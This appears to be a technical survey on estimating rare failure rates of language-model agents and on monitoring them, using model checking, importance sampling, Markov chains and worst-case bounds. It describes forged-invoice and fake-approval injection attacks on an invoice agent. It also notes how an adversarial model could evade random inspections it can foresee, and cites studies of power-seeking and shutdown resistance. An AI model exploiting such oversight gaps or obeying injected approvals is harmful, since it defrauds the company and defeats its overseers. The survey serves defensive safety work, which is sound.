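A company might test 1,000 queries and then receive 100,000. Even if it knew the exact failure rate of every test query, the deployment would probably include riskier ones. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict how much riskier. Let R(n) be the failure rate that only one query in n exceeds. Their method assumes that, for large n,

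> log(−log R(n)) = A − k × log n,

and estimates A and k from the ten riskiest queries in the test.

Suppose that R(100) is 10^-6 and R(1,000) is 10^-4. A tenfold increase in queries divides the exponent by 1.5. If the pattern continues, the next exponents are −2.7 and −1.8, so R(10,000) is about 0.2% and R(100,000) is about 1.7%. The company can expect the worst query in deployment to be well over a hundred times riskier than the worst one likely to appear in the test.

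Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 machine-written queries for each. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes much less computation than sampling answers and judging them. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all their test sizes, forecasts for the riskiest query were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the test queries. They also forecast the total risk, which can be high even if no single query is very dangerous.

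Like ALE, these forecasts depend on a trend continuing beyond the data. They also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, but they can fail even when that is true. Suppose one invoice in 20,000 contains a trick that always fools the agent. A test with 900 invoices has a 96% chance of missing it, and the other invoices would provide no evidence that it exists. A deployment with 90,000 invoices would almost certainly include it.

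### Bounds from the tree of possible outputs

Some calculations with token probabilities give certificates. The possible outputs form a tree in which each step adds one token, and the probability of reaching any point is the product of the token probabilities along the path. If later tokens can't undo a harm, software can stop exploring a branch once the partial output is harmful and count every continuation as harmful. This works for paying a forged invoice, but not for failing to complete a task, because an unfinished output may still complete it.

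Suppose that, after a forged invoice, the model writes "Reject" and stops with probability 90%, writes a call to pay with probability 1%, and starts some other output with probability 9%. The failure rate is then between 1%, if everything in the last group is safe, and 10%, if everything in it is harmful. Now suppose the software explores that 9% and finds that safe, finished outputs account for 8 percentage points, harmful ones for 0.5 and unfinished ones for 0.5. The failure rate is then between 1.5% and 2%. These bounds involve no sampling, so they have no confidence level and are certain if the probabilities and the test for harm are correct.

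*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* adds up the probabilities of only the harmful branches, which gives a lower bound on the probability of harm. Its search favors branches whose internal activations resemble those of harmful answers. If this resemblance were a poor guide, the search would be less productive, but the bound would still hold. In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, and any answer that named one of three chemicals counted as harmful. With a budget of 1,000 tokens at a temperature of 1.0, the lower bound was about 4 × 10^-7, while ordinary sampling gave a 95% interval from zero to 5%.

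The true rate could be anywhere in that range of five orders of magnitude. The lower bound proves that the model can give a flagged answer, which sampling had not shown. It can't show that such answers are rare, because further searching can only raise the bound. A flagged answer also isn't necessarily dangerous, since a refusal that named one of the chemicals would count too.

BEAVER, the tool that Chaudhary and colleagues used to bound leaks of email addresses, computes both a lower and an upper bound on the probability that an output satisfies a property. The property must be prefix-closed, meaning that if an output satisfies it, so does every beginning of that output. "Contains no private email address" is an example. BEAVER keeps a list of partial outputs that have not yet violated the property, along with their probabilities. It repeatedly extends one of them by a token and discards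 any extensions that violate the property. The lower bound is the total probability of the finished outputs that satisfy the property, and the upper bound adds the probability of the outputs still unfinished. In Chaudhary and colleagues' test, the average interval was 52% to 76%, so about 24% of the probability was still unexplored when the search stopped.

Proving that a failure is rare takes much more exploration. To show that the rate is at most 0.1%, the software must find safe, complete outputs whose probabilities add up to at least 99.9%. Even if outputs were only 20 tokens long and the model had two choices at each step, with probabilities of 90% and 10%, the software would have to find more than 100,000 outputs. The method is therefore more promising for short tool calls than for long reasoning.

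### Agents that use tools

None of these studies estimated a failure rate for an agent that calls tools over many steps. Yang and colleagues cite agents as their reason for studying the problem, but their tests stop at 50 tokens of text. Reichherzer and colleagues used short pieces of code. Jones and colleagues studied actions such as seeking power and resisting shutdown, but only by asking a model multiple-choice questions.

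Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations with several turns, which they have not tested. The same idea works for an agent. If the model produces outputs y₁, y₂ and so on from contexts c₁, c₂ and so on, the weight of the run is

> w = [P(y₁ | c₁)/Q(y₁ | c₁)] × [P(y₂ | c₂)/Q(y₂ | c₂)] × …

The probabilities of the tools' results cancel out of the formula, because a given call after a given history has the same chance of each result whichever model made it. The company therefore doesn't need to know how likely a supplier is to reply to an email, only that the test reproduces that likelihood accurately.

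Longer runs require many more samples. The weight of a run with five outputs of 200 tokens contains 1,000 ratios, and at the growth rate in the earlier example, the estimate would need about 10^17 times as many samples. The company could use the second model only for the output that decides whether to pay, which would make all the other ratios 1. But then failures that begin earlier, such as looking up the wrong order, would appear no more often than in a direct test.

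Limited access to the model is another obstacle. Importance sampling, ALE and the tree searches all need detailed token probabilities, and most of them also need the model's internals. A company that rents its model from a provider usually has neither. Weighted ensemble sampling could work without them if the company had another way to spot dangerous partial runs. But copying a partial run would also require copying the state of the agent's inbox, database and bank at that moment, which is possible only in a simulation. A second model that pays forgeries on purpose should run in a simulation anyway.

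Even when their estimates are rough, these methods are useful because they produce examples of failures that an ordinary test would probably never find. If many of the sampled payments followed a fake approval in an email, the company could make the scaffold accept approvals only from the company's own records. It could then prove that no payment relies on an emailed approval, whatever the true failure rate.

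## Model checking an agent with estimated probabilities

Probabilistic model checking describes an agent as a small set of situations, with a fixed probability of moving from each one to another, and calculates the chance of ending in a harmful one. It therefore uses the steps between the task and the outcome, which a failure count ignores because it treats each run as a single trial. The calculation is exact, but the probabilities are estimates and the set of situations is a simplification.

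### From recorded runs to a Markov chain

Engineers first record runs of the agent. They choose a few yes-or-no questions about its situation, such as whether it has looked up past orders. Each combination of answers is an abstract state, so a run of several thousand words becomes a short list of states. For each state, they count how often each state came next and divide by the number of visits. This gives a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one.

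Suppose the company gives the invoice agent 1,000 forged invoices and models each run with four states. In "reading", the agent reads the invoice and its emails. In "checking", it compares the invoice with past orders. Each run ends in "rejected" or "paid", and "paid" is always harmful here because every invoice is forged. Some runs go back from checking to reading, so there are more visits than runs.

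| From | To reading | To checking | To rejected | To paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading (1,250 visits) | – | 625 (50%) | 625 (50%) | 0 |
| Checking (625 visits) | 250 (40%) | – | 350 (56%) | 25 (4%) |

Let r be the probability that the agent eventually pays if it is now reading, and c the same probability if it is now checking. Then

> r = 0.5 × c
>
> c = 0.4 × r + 0.04.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives c = 0.2 × c + 0.04, so c is 5% and r is 2.5%, which means the risk doubles when the agent starts checking.

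Engineers write questions about such chains in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson published in 1994. For example, the formula

> P≤0.03 [ F paid ]

means that the probability of eventually reaching "paid" is at most 3%. It is true in the reading state and false in the checking state. F stands for "eventually", and G stands for "always", so P≥0.97 [ G not paid ] is the same requirement. Writing P=? instead of P≤0.03 asks for the probability itself.

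A program called a model checker solves the equations for larger chains. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates one such program, Storm, on a children's board game. Even this simple game has about 22,500 states.

### What the chain adds to a failure count

The agent paid in 25 of the 1,000 runs, or 2.5%, exactly the rate the chain gives. The chain always reproduces the observed failure rate if every run finishes and the probabilities are plain frequencies from those same runs. This holds even if the agent's next step depends on more than the current state, because the chain only adds up the moves that the runs made. The company therefore learns nothing new about the overall rate from the chain. For an upper bound, the company should apply the Clopper–Pearson formula to the 25 failures.

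The chain can also estimate the risk partway through a run, which a monitor could use to decide when to step in. It can predict the effect of a change without the company running the agent again. For example, if the scaffold rejected an invoice whenever the agent tried to go back and reread it, c would fall to 4% and r to 2%.

A chain can also combine tests that start from different states. Suppose one run in 1,000 reaches a dangerous state, and one in 1,000 of those goes on to pay. Measuring the resulting rate of one in a million directly would take millions of runs. A few thousand runs from the beginning and a few thousand more from saved copies of the dangerous state would give a rough estimate.

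All these answers assume that the current state contains everything about the past that affects the future. This assumption is the Markov property.

### ProbGuard

In *PROBGUARD*, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026) use a learned chain to predict harm during a run. Their monitor, ProbGuard, finds the agent's current state and the probability that the agent will stay safe from there. It intervenes if this probability is below a threshold θ, so a higher θ is stricter. The chain stays fixed during use, so the system can calculate the risk of every state in advance. With a table of up to 32 states, each check took less than 50 milliseconds.

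In one ProbGuard example, a household agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Each state records whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether time has run out. When the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off, it turned the stove on next in 31 of 184 cases, or 16.85%. Leaving the kitchen with the stove on breaks no rule at first, but it makes a violation more likely. In an illustration with θ set to 0.9, the agent plans to leave and its probability of staying safe is 0.86, which is below θ. ProbGuard then adds a warning to the model's prompt, naming the rule and the risky move. In another mode, it stops the task.

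Wang and colleagues tested both modes on simulated household tasks, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model. They learned each task's chain from 30 runs. This table's last column divides the drop in completed tasks by the drop in unsafe outcomes.

| Intervention | θ | Unsafe outcomes | Completed tasks | Completions lost per unsafe outcome prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% | – |
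| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% | 0.9 |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 0.9 |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% | 1.1 |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 1.3 |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% | 0.4 |

At its strictest setting, ProbGuard prevented 94% of unsafe outcomes, but the agent completed only about one task in ten. Canceling 94% of tasks at random would prevent the same share of unsafe outcomes, and the agent would complete 3.8% of tasks. ProbGuard's predictions are clearly better than chance, but at this setting most of the safety comes from stopping nearly all tasks.

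Warnings offered a better tradeoff, preventing 65% of unsafe outcomes while preserving 80% of completions. But a warning only works if the model follows it, so this result could change with a different model.

The other test used Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written code and contains no language model. In seven simulated scenarios that ended in a collision or a traffic violation, ProbGuard always gave a warning first. With θ at 0.3 it raised no false alarms on safe drives, and its warnings came on average 0.01 to 15.84 seconds ahead, depending on the scenario. A warning 0.01 seconds ahead is useless, since each check takes about a tenth of a second.

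With θ at 0.7, the average warning was longest, at 38.66 seconds, but the false-alarm rate on safe drives was 100%, so the early warnings are little evidence that the alarm predicted danger. Even at 0.5 the false-alarm rate was 75%, so of the three settings only 0.3 looks practical.

Wang and colleagues also calculated how many runs they would need to be 95% confident that a probability computed from a chain was within ten percentage points of the true value. The household tasks needed between 530 and about 100,000 runs. The driving scenarios needed 185 to 1,016, for a weaker guarantee that covers only the probability the monitor checks. They used 30 runs in both domains, and say they wanted to see whether the warnings were useful, not to certify the chains. A figure like 0.86 can therefore reasonably trigger an alarm, but it does not bound the true probability. Even with enough runs, a margin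 of ten percentage points would be far too wide to show that the invoice agent rarely pays forgeries.

### Learning the model during use

ProbGuard learns its chain before deployment, whereas *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) proposes to keep updating the chain while the agent works. The developer adds a line of code that records each tool call as a move between states. A background program updates the frequencies of these moves and regularly passes the new model to Storm, which can alert a person if a probability crosses a limit.

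Koohestani applies this to RepairAgent, an agent that fixes software bugs. Its states include "collect information" and "try to fix the bug". In an illustrative example, after forming a hypothesis, the agent searches the code 75% of the time and looks for similar function calls the other 25%. Storm can use such a model to estimate how many more steps a repair will take, and a very high number suggests that the agent is stuck in a loop. AgentGuard is a proof of concept, and the paper does not report how accurate its predictions are.

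AgentGuard's model is a Markov decision process, which leaves the choice of tool open. Koohestani suggests using Storm to compute the *maximum* probability of success, but this is the probability if the agent always chose the best tool, and the real agent might do much worse. To predict its behavior, the calculation has to include how often it chooses each tool. Each state then has only one option, which makes the model a Markov chain as Volk and colleagues define it.

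Learning during use is also a problem for the invoice agent because the scaffold cannot tell a forged invoice from a genuine one, so it cannot record that a payment was harmful. The estimated risk would stay at zero until somebody discovered a forgery, perhaps months later. The company would still need tests with invoices it knows are forged.

### Making the Markov property true

Some methods ensure that the agent has the Markov property. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, build each prompt from the current state alone. They fix the random seed, so the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. The user supplies the rules of the environment, including its probabilities. Starting from the first state, the tool asks the model for an action, adds every state that could follow, and repeats until it finds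 no new states. Storm then computes the exact probability of harm.

The tests covered five small open models. In one task, the agent crosses a frozen lake, a grid of 16 squares with four holes, where each move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time. Four of the models had a 96% to 98% probability of falling into a hole, compared with 18% for a program trained specifically on such tasks. The fifth, Mistral 7B, never fell in, but it had no chance of reaching the goal because it could reach only four squares and the shortest path covers seven.

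These results are exact for one seed. With another seed, the model might choose different actions, and a deployed agent would normally sample a new answer each time. The method also needs at least one model call for every state it reaches. A small reasoning model took more than four hours on the lake's 17 states and timed out after five hours on a stock-trading task.

An engineer could use this idea by having the scaffold build each prompt from a short, fixed record instead of the full conversation. The invoice agent could do this only in part, because it has to read the invoice, which could contain any text.

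The opposite approach is to make the entire text the state. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) does this for token-by-token generation. Nothing is missing from the state, so the Markov property holds, but the number of states grows very quickly. For only five tokens after the words "The player won because", Mistral-7B's chain had about 255,000 states and took more than six hours to build and about seven more to check.

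Even those states cover only part of what the model could write. At each step, the tool keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen share or it reaches a maximum number of tokens. It sends everything else to a single end state. With a share of 80%, five steps may retain only 0.8^5, or 33%, of the total probability, and less if the tool reaches the maximum first. One test used ten steps and a share of 60%, which may retain as little as 0.6%.

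This method's estimate of the probability of harm is therefore a lower bound, like those from the tree searches for harmful outputs, and an estimate of zero does not show that a model is safe. The omitted tokens can change the estimate. For Gemma-2B, raising the limit from 9 to 32,000 tokens per step increased the probability of text that leaned toward male words from 0.4% to 0.5%, and the number of states from 499 to 9,637.

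The method is more convincing when it finds a problem. Given the opening words of the novel *Lolita*, Gemma-7B had at least a 33% probability of continuing with text closely similar to the novel's, compared with 6% for Gemma-2B.

### Statistical model checking

Statistical model checking runs the whole agent many times, as the earlier tests with forged invoices did, and measures the share of runs that satisfy the formula, so it doesn't need a chain.

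A result called Hoeffding's inequality gives a sufficient number of runs. To have a probability of at most δ that the observed share is wrong by more than ε, the tester needs

> N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

An error of at most one percentage point with 95% confidence (ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05) requires N = 18,445 runs. N does not depend on how long the runs are, how many situations the agent can be in, or how much of its history the model uses. The runs only have to be independent draws from the test distribution.

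With an error of ten percentage points, the formula gives 185 runs, the same as the lowest figure Wang and colleagues calculated for driving. The formula requires far more runs than necessary when harms are rare. An error of 0.1 percentage points would take about 1.8 million runs, although about 3,000 runs without a failure are enough to bound a failure rate at 0.1%.

Statistical model checking estimates the risk only from the point where the runs begin. To estimate the risk partway through a run to within ten percentage points, the company would have to copy the agent's situation and run 185 continuations from it. A monitor can't do that before every step, but it can look up the risk from a chain almost instantly.

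The company can easily check that number against its recorded runs. Suppose 500 of its 1,000 runs reached the checking state at least once. All 25 payments came from that state, so 5% of those runs ended in payment, which agrees with the chain. If the company used new runs to repeat this comparison for every state, large differences would show where the chain was wrong.

### When the past matters

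Because a language model's next output depends on its whole context, two visits to the same abstract state can carry very different risks.

The prediction that banning rereading would reduce harmful payments from 2.5% to 2% relies on the chain's assumption that the agent is equally likely to pay on its first visit to the checking state and on later ones. The true rate after the ban could be anywhere from zero, if all 25 payments came after the agent had reread the invoice, to 2.5%, if none did. The counts in the table can't narrow this range.

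Engineers can fix such problems by adding history to the state, for example by separating first visits from later ones. Wang and colleagues do this for traffic rules with deadlines. One rule requires a car to start moving within ten seconds of a green light if the way is clear, so they add a countdown to the state. But each yes-or-no fact added to the state can double the number of states, leaving fewer visits from which to estimate each probability.

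*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents TraceToChain, a program that tests whether recorded runs fit a Markov chain. It groups similar steps into states, fits a chain and accepts the chain only if it passes two checks. The first compares the number of steps that successful runs took with the number the chain predicts. The second tests whether using the last two states instead of only the last one improves predictions of the next state enough to justify a more complicated model.

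The program accepted all 30 artificial data sets generated from a true Markov chain. On 15 data sets from a process with a two-step memory, the comparison of one-step and two-step memory caught the problem every time, but the check on the number of steps never did. A chain can therefore predict when runs succeed and still be wrong about the steps that lead to success.

In the main experiment, the program fitted a chain to 200 runs of each of seven agent frameworks and compared it with 200 other runs. All seven chains passed. The lowest p-value was 0.78, and a value below 0.05 would have counted against the chain. The predicted share of runs that had succeeded by a given step was off by at most 5.3 percentage points.

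But these runs were also artificial. They came from Markov chains with some noise added, so the experiment shows that the program can recover a chain when there is one. As the paper acknowledges, the experiment doesn't show that real agents behave like Markov chains, and tests on recorded runs from real benchmarks are still to come. An error of five percentage points under such favorable conditions also suggests that 200 runs are too few to estimate the probability of rare harms.

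A real agent could pass the memory check and still have a long memory. In the invoice example, the state before "checking" is always "reading", so looking back one extra step can't show whether the agent has reread the invoice.

### Harmful paths that the states hide

The choice of states can hide a danger even when the counts are accurate. Suppose that in 50 of the 625 visits to the checking state, the agent had read an email with a fake approval from a manager. It paid immediately after 20 of those visits, and after only 5 of the other 575. The probability of immediate payment was 40% with a fake approval and 0.9% without one, but the chain uses 4% for both. A monitor with θ at 0.9 would calculate a 95% chance of staying safe and let all these runs continue.

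Adding the question "Does an email claim that a manager approved this?" would reveal the difference, but someone has to think of it. Wang and colleagues rely on experts to choose the questions and warn that their error guarantee does not cover a poor choice. Collecting more runs would only give the company a more precise estimate of the misleading average.

### Transitions that never occurred

A small sample will miss some moves that the agent could make, and plain frequencies give these moves a probability of zero. If none of 30 runs ended in payment, the chain's estimated risk of payment would be zero, although the 95% upper confidence bound is 9.5%.

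ProbGuard and TraceToChain both use Laplace smoothing to avoid these zeros. In the version that Wang and colleagues use, one imaginary observation is added to every move that the engineers consider possible:

> probability = (count + 1) / (visits + number of possible next states).

The invoice agent could pay straight from the reading state, though it never did so in 1,250 visits. With three possible next states, smoothing gives this move a probability of 1/1,253, or 0.08%. With only 30 runs, which would include about 37 visits, the probability would be 1/40, or 2.5%. That is as high as the agent's entire observed risk, and it results from the smoothing formula rather than the agent's observed behavior. Smoothing may make a monitor more cautious, but the smoothed estimate is not an upper bound.

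### Small errors that grow

Some chains greatly magnify errors in their probabilities. Suppose the invoice agent asks a supplier to confirm a forged invoice and then checks its inbox every minute. At each check, there is a 0.1% chance that the supplier exposes the forgery and a 0.01% chance that the agent gives up waiting and pays. Otherwise it keeps waiting. The probability that it eventually pays is

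> 0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.001) = 9.1%.

If the true chance of giving up is 0.02% per check, the answer is 16.7%. An error of 0.01 percentage points has changed the result by more than seven percentage points. The company would need a great deal of data to notice the error, since 10,000 inbox checks would include only one or two such payments on average.

Wang and colleagues calculate how strongly each of their chains can magnify errors. The factor was between 1 and 481 for the household tasks, which explains why some of those tasks needed so many runs. For driving it was between 10 million and 100 million, because the car stayed in the same abstract state from one moment to the next more than 99.9% of the time. No realistic number of runs could offset this, so they used plain frequencies for driving instead of smoothing.

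Plain frequencies help because the errors in separate moves cancel when all the counts come from the same complete runs. This is why the invoice agent's chain gave exactly the observed 2.5%. The errors no longer cancel if the company smooths the counts, changes a probability to predict the effect of a new rule, or combines tests that started in different places.

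## Leaving some choices arbitrary and giving others probabilities

A Markov chain assigns a probability to every step an agent can take, while a worst-case proof assigns none to the model's outputs. A company may want something in between if it has good test data on how its agent handles ordinary invoices but none on what the agent does after reading an email written to mislead it. A Markov decision process can describe both situations because it assigns probabilities to some steps and leaves others as open choices.

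### From a chain to a worst case

A policy is a rule that picks an option at every open choice, and it may use everything that has happened in the run so far. Each policy turns the decision process into an ordinary chain with its own probability of harm, and a safety analysis takes the highest of these. Let V(s) be the highest probability of harm starting from state s. V is 1 in a harmful state and 0 once a run has ended safely. Elsewhere,

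> V(s) = max over options a of Σ P(s, a, s′) × V(s′), summing over next states s′.

V is an average over what might happen next where there is only one option, and the value of the worst option where the model may do anything.

In the invoice agent's chain for forged invoices, the agent moves from "reading" to "checking" half the time and otherwise rejects the invoice. From "checking", it returns to "reading" 40% of the time, rejects the invoice 56% of the time and pays it 4% of the time. Suppose the scaffold also blocks every payment until the agent has looked up past orders, so "reading" can lead only to "checking" or rejection, whatever the model outputs.

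| Steps left open | Highest probability of paying a forged invoice |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5% |
| Reading | 6.7% |
| Checking | 50% |
| Both | 100% |

The decision process is just the chain when no steps are open, as it was when Gross and colleagues had a real model make every choice. If both steps are open, the result is the same as in a worst-case analysis, which can't rule out that a forgery is paid.

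The 6.7% comes from a policy that always sends the invoice back for another check until the agent either pays (4% per check) or rejects (56% per check). A company might use this row if only the reading step sees emails from outside. The scaffold could make a separate model call for the checking step and pass it only the payee, the amount and the past orders.

The 4% must then hold on every visit to the checking state, however the agent got there. In an earlier example, the 4% was an average of two rates, 40% after a fake approval from a manager and 0.9% otherwise. If the checking call's input includes the emails, an attacker could supply a fake approval every time, and the agent might pay 40% of the forgeries or more. A probability that follows an open choice therefore has to be a worst case over the situations that choice can create.

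### Tasks that contain untrusted text

Now suppose that 98% of the company's invoices arrive as electronic records with fixed fields, and 2% come with an email or other free text from outside. Count any payment that the company doesn't owe as harm. Tests on the first kind give a failure rate of at most 0.001. The company has no useful tests for the second kind, since an attacker could write anything, so it treats the model as arbitrary once free text enters the context. An arbitrary model can send £1,000 to any registered supplier, so the bound is

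> 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.02098, or about 0.021.

About 95% of this bound comes from the small group of tasks with free text. Further tests on the other invoices would barely help, since even a rate of zero there would leave the bound at 0.02.

Changing the scaffold helps far more. It can mark a run as soon as free text enters the context, refuse every later call to pay, and pass the invoice to a member of staff. Engineers can prove that no marked run makes a payment, and the bound becomes

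> 0.02 × 0 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.00098, or about 0.001.

At 20 invoices a day, staff would have to handle about two invoices every five days. The proof must cover every way free text can reach the model. If the agent keeps notes between runs, for example, the scaffold has to mark the notes too.

The 2% figure comes from past invoices, but outsiders decide whether to attach free text. If a fraudster sends enough emails to raise the share to 30%, the first bound rises to about 0.30. The second bound stays below 0.001 at any share, because its proof doesn't depend on how often free text arrives. The first bound is also an average over all tasks, and for the fraudster's own invoice the bound is 100%.

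In the second design, a fraudster can still attach text to so many invoices that staff have to process most of them. Forgeries that use only the fixed fields are a more serious problem, because more of them could push the failure rate of ordinary invoices above 0.001.

### What an open choice may depend on

Computer scientists combined random and open choices to reason about randomized software long before language models existed. In 1985 Dexter Kozen adapted Dijkstra's approach to programs by replacing open choices with random ones. *Correctness by construction for probabilistic programs* (McIver and Morgan, 2020) describes pGCL, a small language that restored the open choices and kept the random ones. *A New Proof Rule for Almost-Sure Termination* (2017) points out that pGCL programs are essentially Markov decision processes. Roberto Segala and Nancy Lynch developed a similar model in 1994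 through their work on distributed systems. In their probabilistic automata, each option leads to a probability distribution over next states instead of a single state.

pGCL's rules work backwards through a program to find the guaranteed chance of a good result, taking an average at each random choice and a minimum at each arbitrary one. McIver and Morgan use two coins to show why the order of the choices matters. One statement flips a coin that lands heads with probability p, and another sets a second coin arbitrarily. If the flip comes first, the guaranteed chance that the coins match is zero, because the second coin can always be set to the opposite of the first. If the arbitrary choice comes first, the guaranteed chance is the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is 50% for a fair coin.

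The same thing can happen with random inspections. Suppose staff inspect one payment in ten before it is sent, and always recognize a bad one. If the scaffold picks which payments to inspect after the model has requested them, inspection stops 10% of bad payments even when the model is arbitrary. But if the scaffold picks in advance and the agent can read the list, an arbitrary model may make bad payments only when they won't be inspected, and inspection stops none. A formal model that puts the request and the selection in the wrong order gives the wrong bound.

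*Building a Theory of Distributed Systems* (Lynch, 2025) describes a related difficulty with probabilistic automata. Their open choices could depend on internal details of a run, so later versions of the theory had to restrict them. The model checker Storm can also analyze policies that use only part of the state, although no algorithm can solve every problem of this kind. Volk and colleagues tried this on a version of the children's board game they used, in which some fruit is removed from the trees before play starts. The best players win 66.6% of games if they can see the trees and 66.0% if they can't. For a safety claim, it is cautious to assume that the model has access to the full state, because this can only make the bound too high.

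### Probabilities known only within a range

McIver and Morgan's language also includes a "capricious coin", which lands heads or tails with a probability of at least 1/3 each, so the probability of heads can be anywhere from 1/3 to 2/3. If the two minimums added up to 1, this would be an ordinary random choice, and if both were zero, it would be an arbitrary one. An arbitrary model is therefore the extreme case of a model whose probabilities lie within known ranges.

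An interval Markov decision process gives every move a range of this kind, and the analysis uses the worst probabilities that fit those ranges. These models suit estimates from test runs because such estimates always have a margin of error. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) describes a simple way to build one with 95% confidence that every range contains its true probability. The method divides the permitted 5% error equally among the moves and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval for each. The invoice agent's chain has six moves if we drop the rule against paying before a lookup, so each interval is allowed to be wrong 0.83% of the time.

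| Move | Observed | Range | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading to checking | 50% | 46.2% to 53.8% | 53.3% |
| Reading to rejected | 50% | 46.2% to 53.8% | 46.2% |
| Reading to paid | 0% | 0% to 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Checking to reading | 40% | 34.8% to 45.3% | 42.8% |
| Checking to rejected | 56% | 50.7% to 61.3% | 50.7% |
| Checking to paid | 4% | 2.2% to 6.5% | 6.5% |

The last column can't simply use the end of each range, because the probabilities of leaving a state must add up to 100%. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard method, which starts every move at the bottom of its range and then assigns the remaining probability to the worst destination first, up to its limit. For the checking state, the bottoms add up to 87.7%, which leaves 12.3%. Payment gets 4.3 percentage points, which brings it to its limit, and returning to reading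 gets the other 8.0.

Solving the chain with these values gives upper bounds of 5.1% on the probability of paying a forged invoice from the reading state and 8.7% from the checking state, compared with estimates of 2.5% and 5%. A direct Clopper–Pearson bound on 25 payments in 1,000 runs is 3.5%, which is better if the company only wants the overall rate. The ranges are more useful for predicting the effect of a new rule. For example, restoring the rule against early payments replaces the range of 0% to 0.4% with a proven zero and lowers the bound from 5.1% to 4.6%.

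The choice of interval makes a large difference for rare moves. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses Hoeffding's inequality, which would extend the range for payment from the checking state to 10.6% instead of 6.5%.

These bounds still assume that the current state contains everything relevant about the past, but they allow the probabilities to drift. Suilen and colleagues explain that the worst case in this kind of model is the same whether each probability stays fixed or changes within its range at every step. The method also treats the ranges for different states as unrelated. If one weakness in the language model affects several states, accounting for that connection could lower the bound, but the general problem is then NP-hard, so no known method solves all large cases efficiently.

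*Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) calls a model unstable if it has a range that starts at zero but includes larger values, and shows that claims about long-run behavior require stronger methods for unstable models. Suppose an agent waits for an email and has some chance of giving up each minute. The agent will eventually stop waiting if that chance is at least 0.01%, but it might wait forever if the range includes zero. The question about payments is simpler, because its worst case puts the chance of an early payment at the top of the range.

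Small probability ranges can still produce wide bounds. In the board game with no stolen fruit, the best players win 63% of the time with a fair die. Volk and colleagues let the probability of each face vary from 5/36 to 7/36 instead of fixing it at 1/6. The best chance of winning then ranged from 43%, when the probabilities were chosen to hurt the players, to 80%, when they were chosen to help them.

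### Adding up risks without assuming independence

Knowing the probability of each error does not settle how often several occur together. For two events A and B, the Fréchet bounds give the limits:

> max(P(A), P(B)) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, P(A) + P(B))
>
> max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)).

The upper limit on "A or B" is the union bound, which also works for any number of events.

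*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a monitor that decides whether an agent may send data outside a company. In one example, the agent tries to use two messages in a request to an external service. The rule forbids this if either message contains confidential information about the company. A classifier gives the first message a 0.45 probability of containing such information, and the second 0.25.

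Suppose a request contains two messages, with probabilities 0.45 and 0.25 of being confidential. A monitor that blocks messages with a probability above 0.5 passes both, but the relevant risk is that at least one is confidential. If the two are independent, that probability is 1 − 0.55 × 0.75, or about 0.59. It is 0.70 in the worst case, where they are never both confidential, and 0.45 if the second is confidential only when the first is. A monitor that applies the 0.5 threshold to this combined risk would block the request if it assumed either independence or the worst case. With a threshold of 0.6, it would block the request only if it assumed the worst case.

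Assuming independence can produce much larger errors. The same group notes that an agent might run a redaction tool, which removes sensitive data, twice on the same file. A tool that fails 10% of the time would fail on both runs 1% of the time if the failures were independent, but 10% of the time if it always missed the same things. *Probabilistic Inference for Datalog with Correlated Inputs* (Wang, Halalingaiah and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example with invented rules. Assuming independence puts a patient's risk of heart disease at 0.07%, while the known correlations imply 1.5% to 2.1%. The paper's system, Praline, computes such ranges when users know only some of the correlations.

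### A monitor that computes the worst correlation

Solko-Breslin and colleagues make no assumption about which action the language model will choose, but assign probabilities to the files and tools. Before each action, the monitor calculates the highest possible probability that the action breaks the policy, and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a threshold.

Suppose an agent redacts file a, combines the result with file b and prepares to email the output to a supplier. File a is sensitive with probability 0.9, file b is sensitive with probability 0.2, and redaction fails with probability 0.1. The output is sensitive if b is, or if a is sensitive and its redaction fails. If these three events are independent, the output is sensitive with probability 0.272. In the worst case, redaction fails only when a is sensitive, and b is sensitive only when redaction succeeds, so the probability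 rises to its upper bound of 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.30.

For longer runs, software finds this worst case with a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem. The unknowns are the probabilities of each combination of facts, such as "a sensitive, b not sensitive, redaction fails". There are eight combinations here. The program maximizes the total probability of those in which the output is sensitive, while matching the three given probabilities and making all eight unknowns sum to 1. The answer is exact, but each extra fact doubles the number of combinations, and 30 facts produce more than a billion.

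Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore use a relaxation, an easier problem that tracks only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts. For 30 facts, that means 465 numbers. The numbers must satisfy several conditions that hold for every genuine probability distribution. Because these conditions exclude no genuine distribution, the maximum is never too low. It may be too high, since some sets of numbers meet the conditions without matching any genuine distribution.

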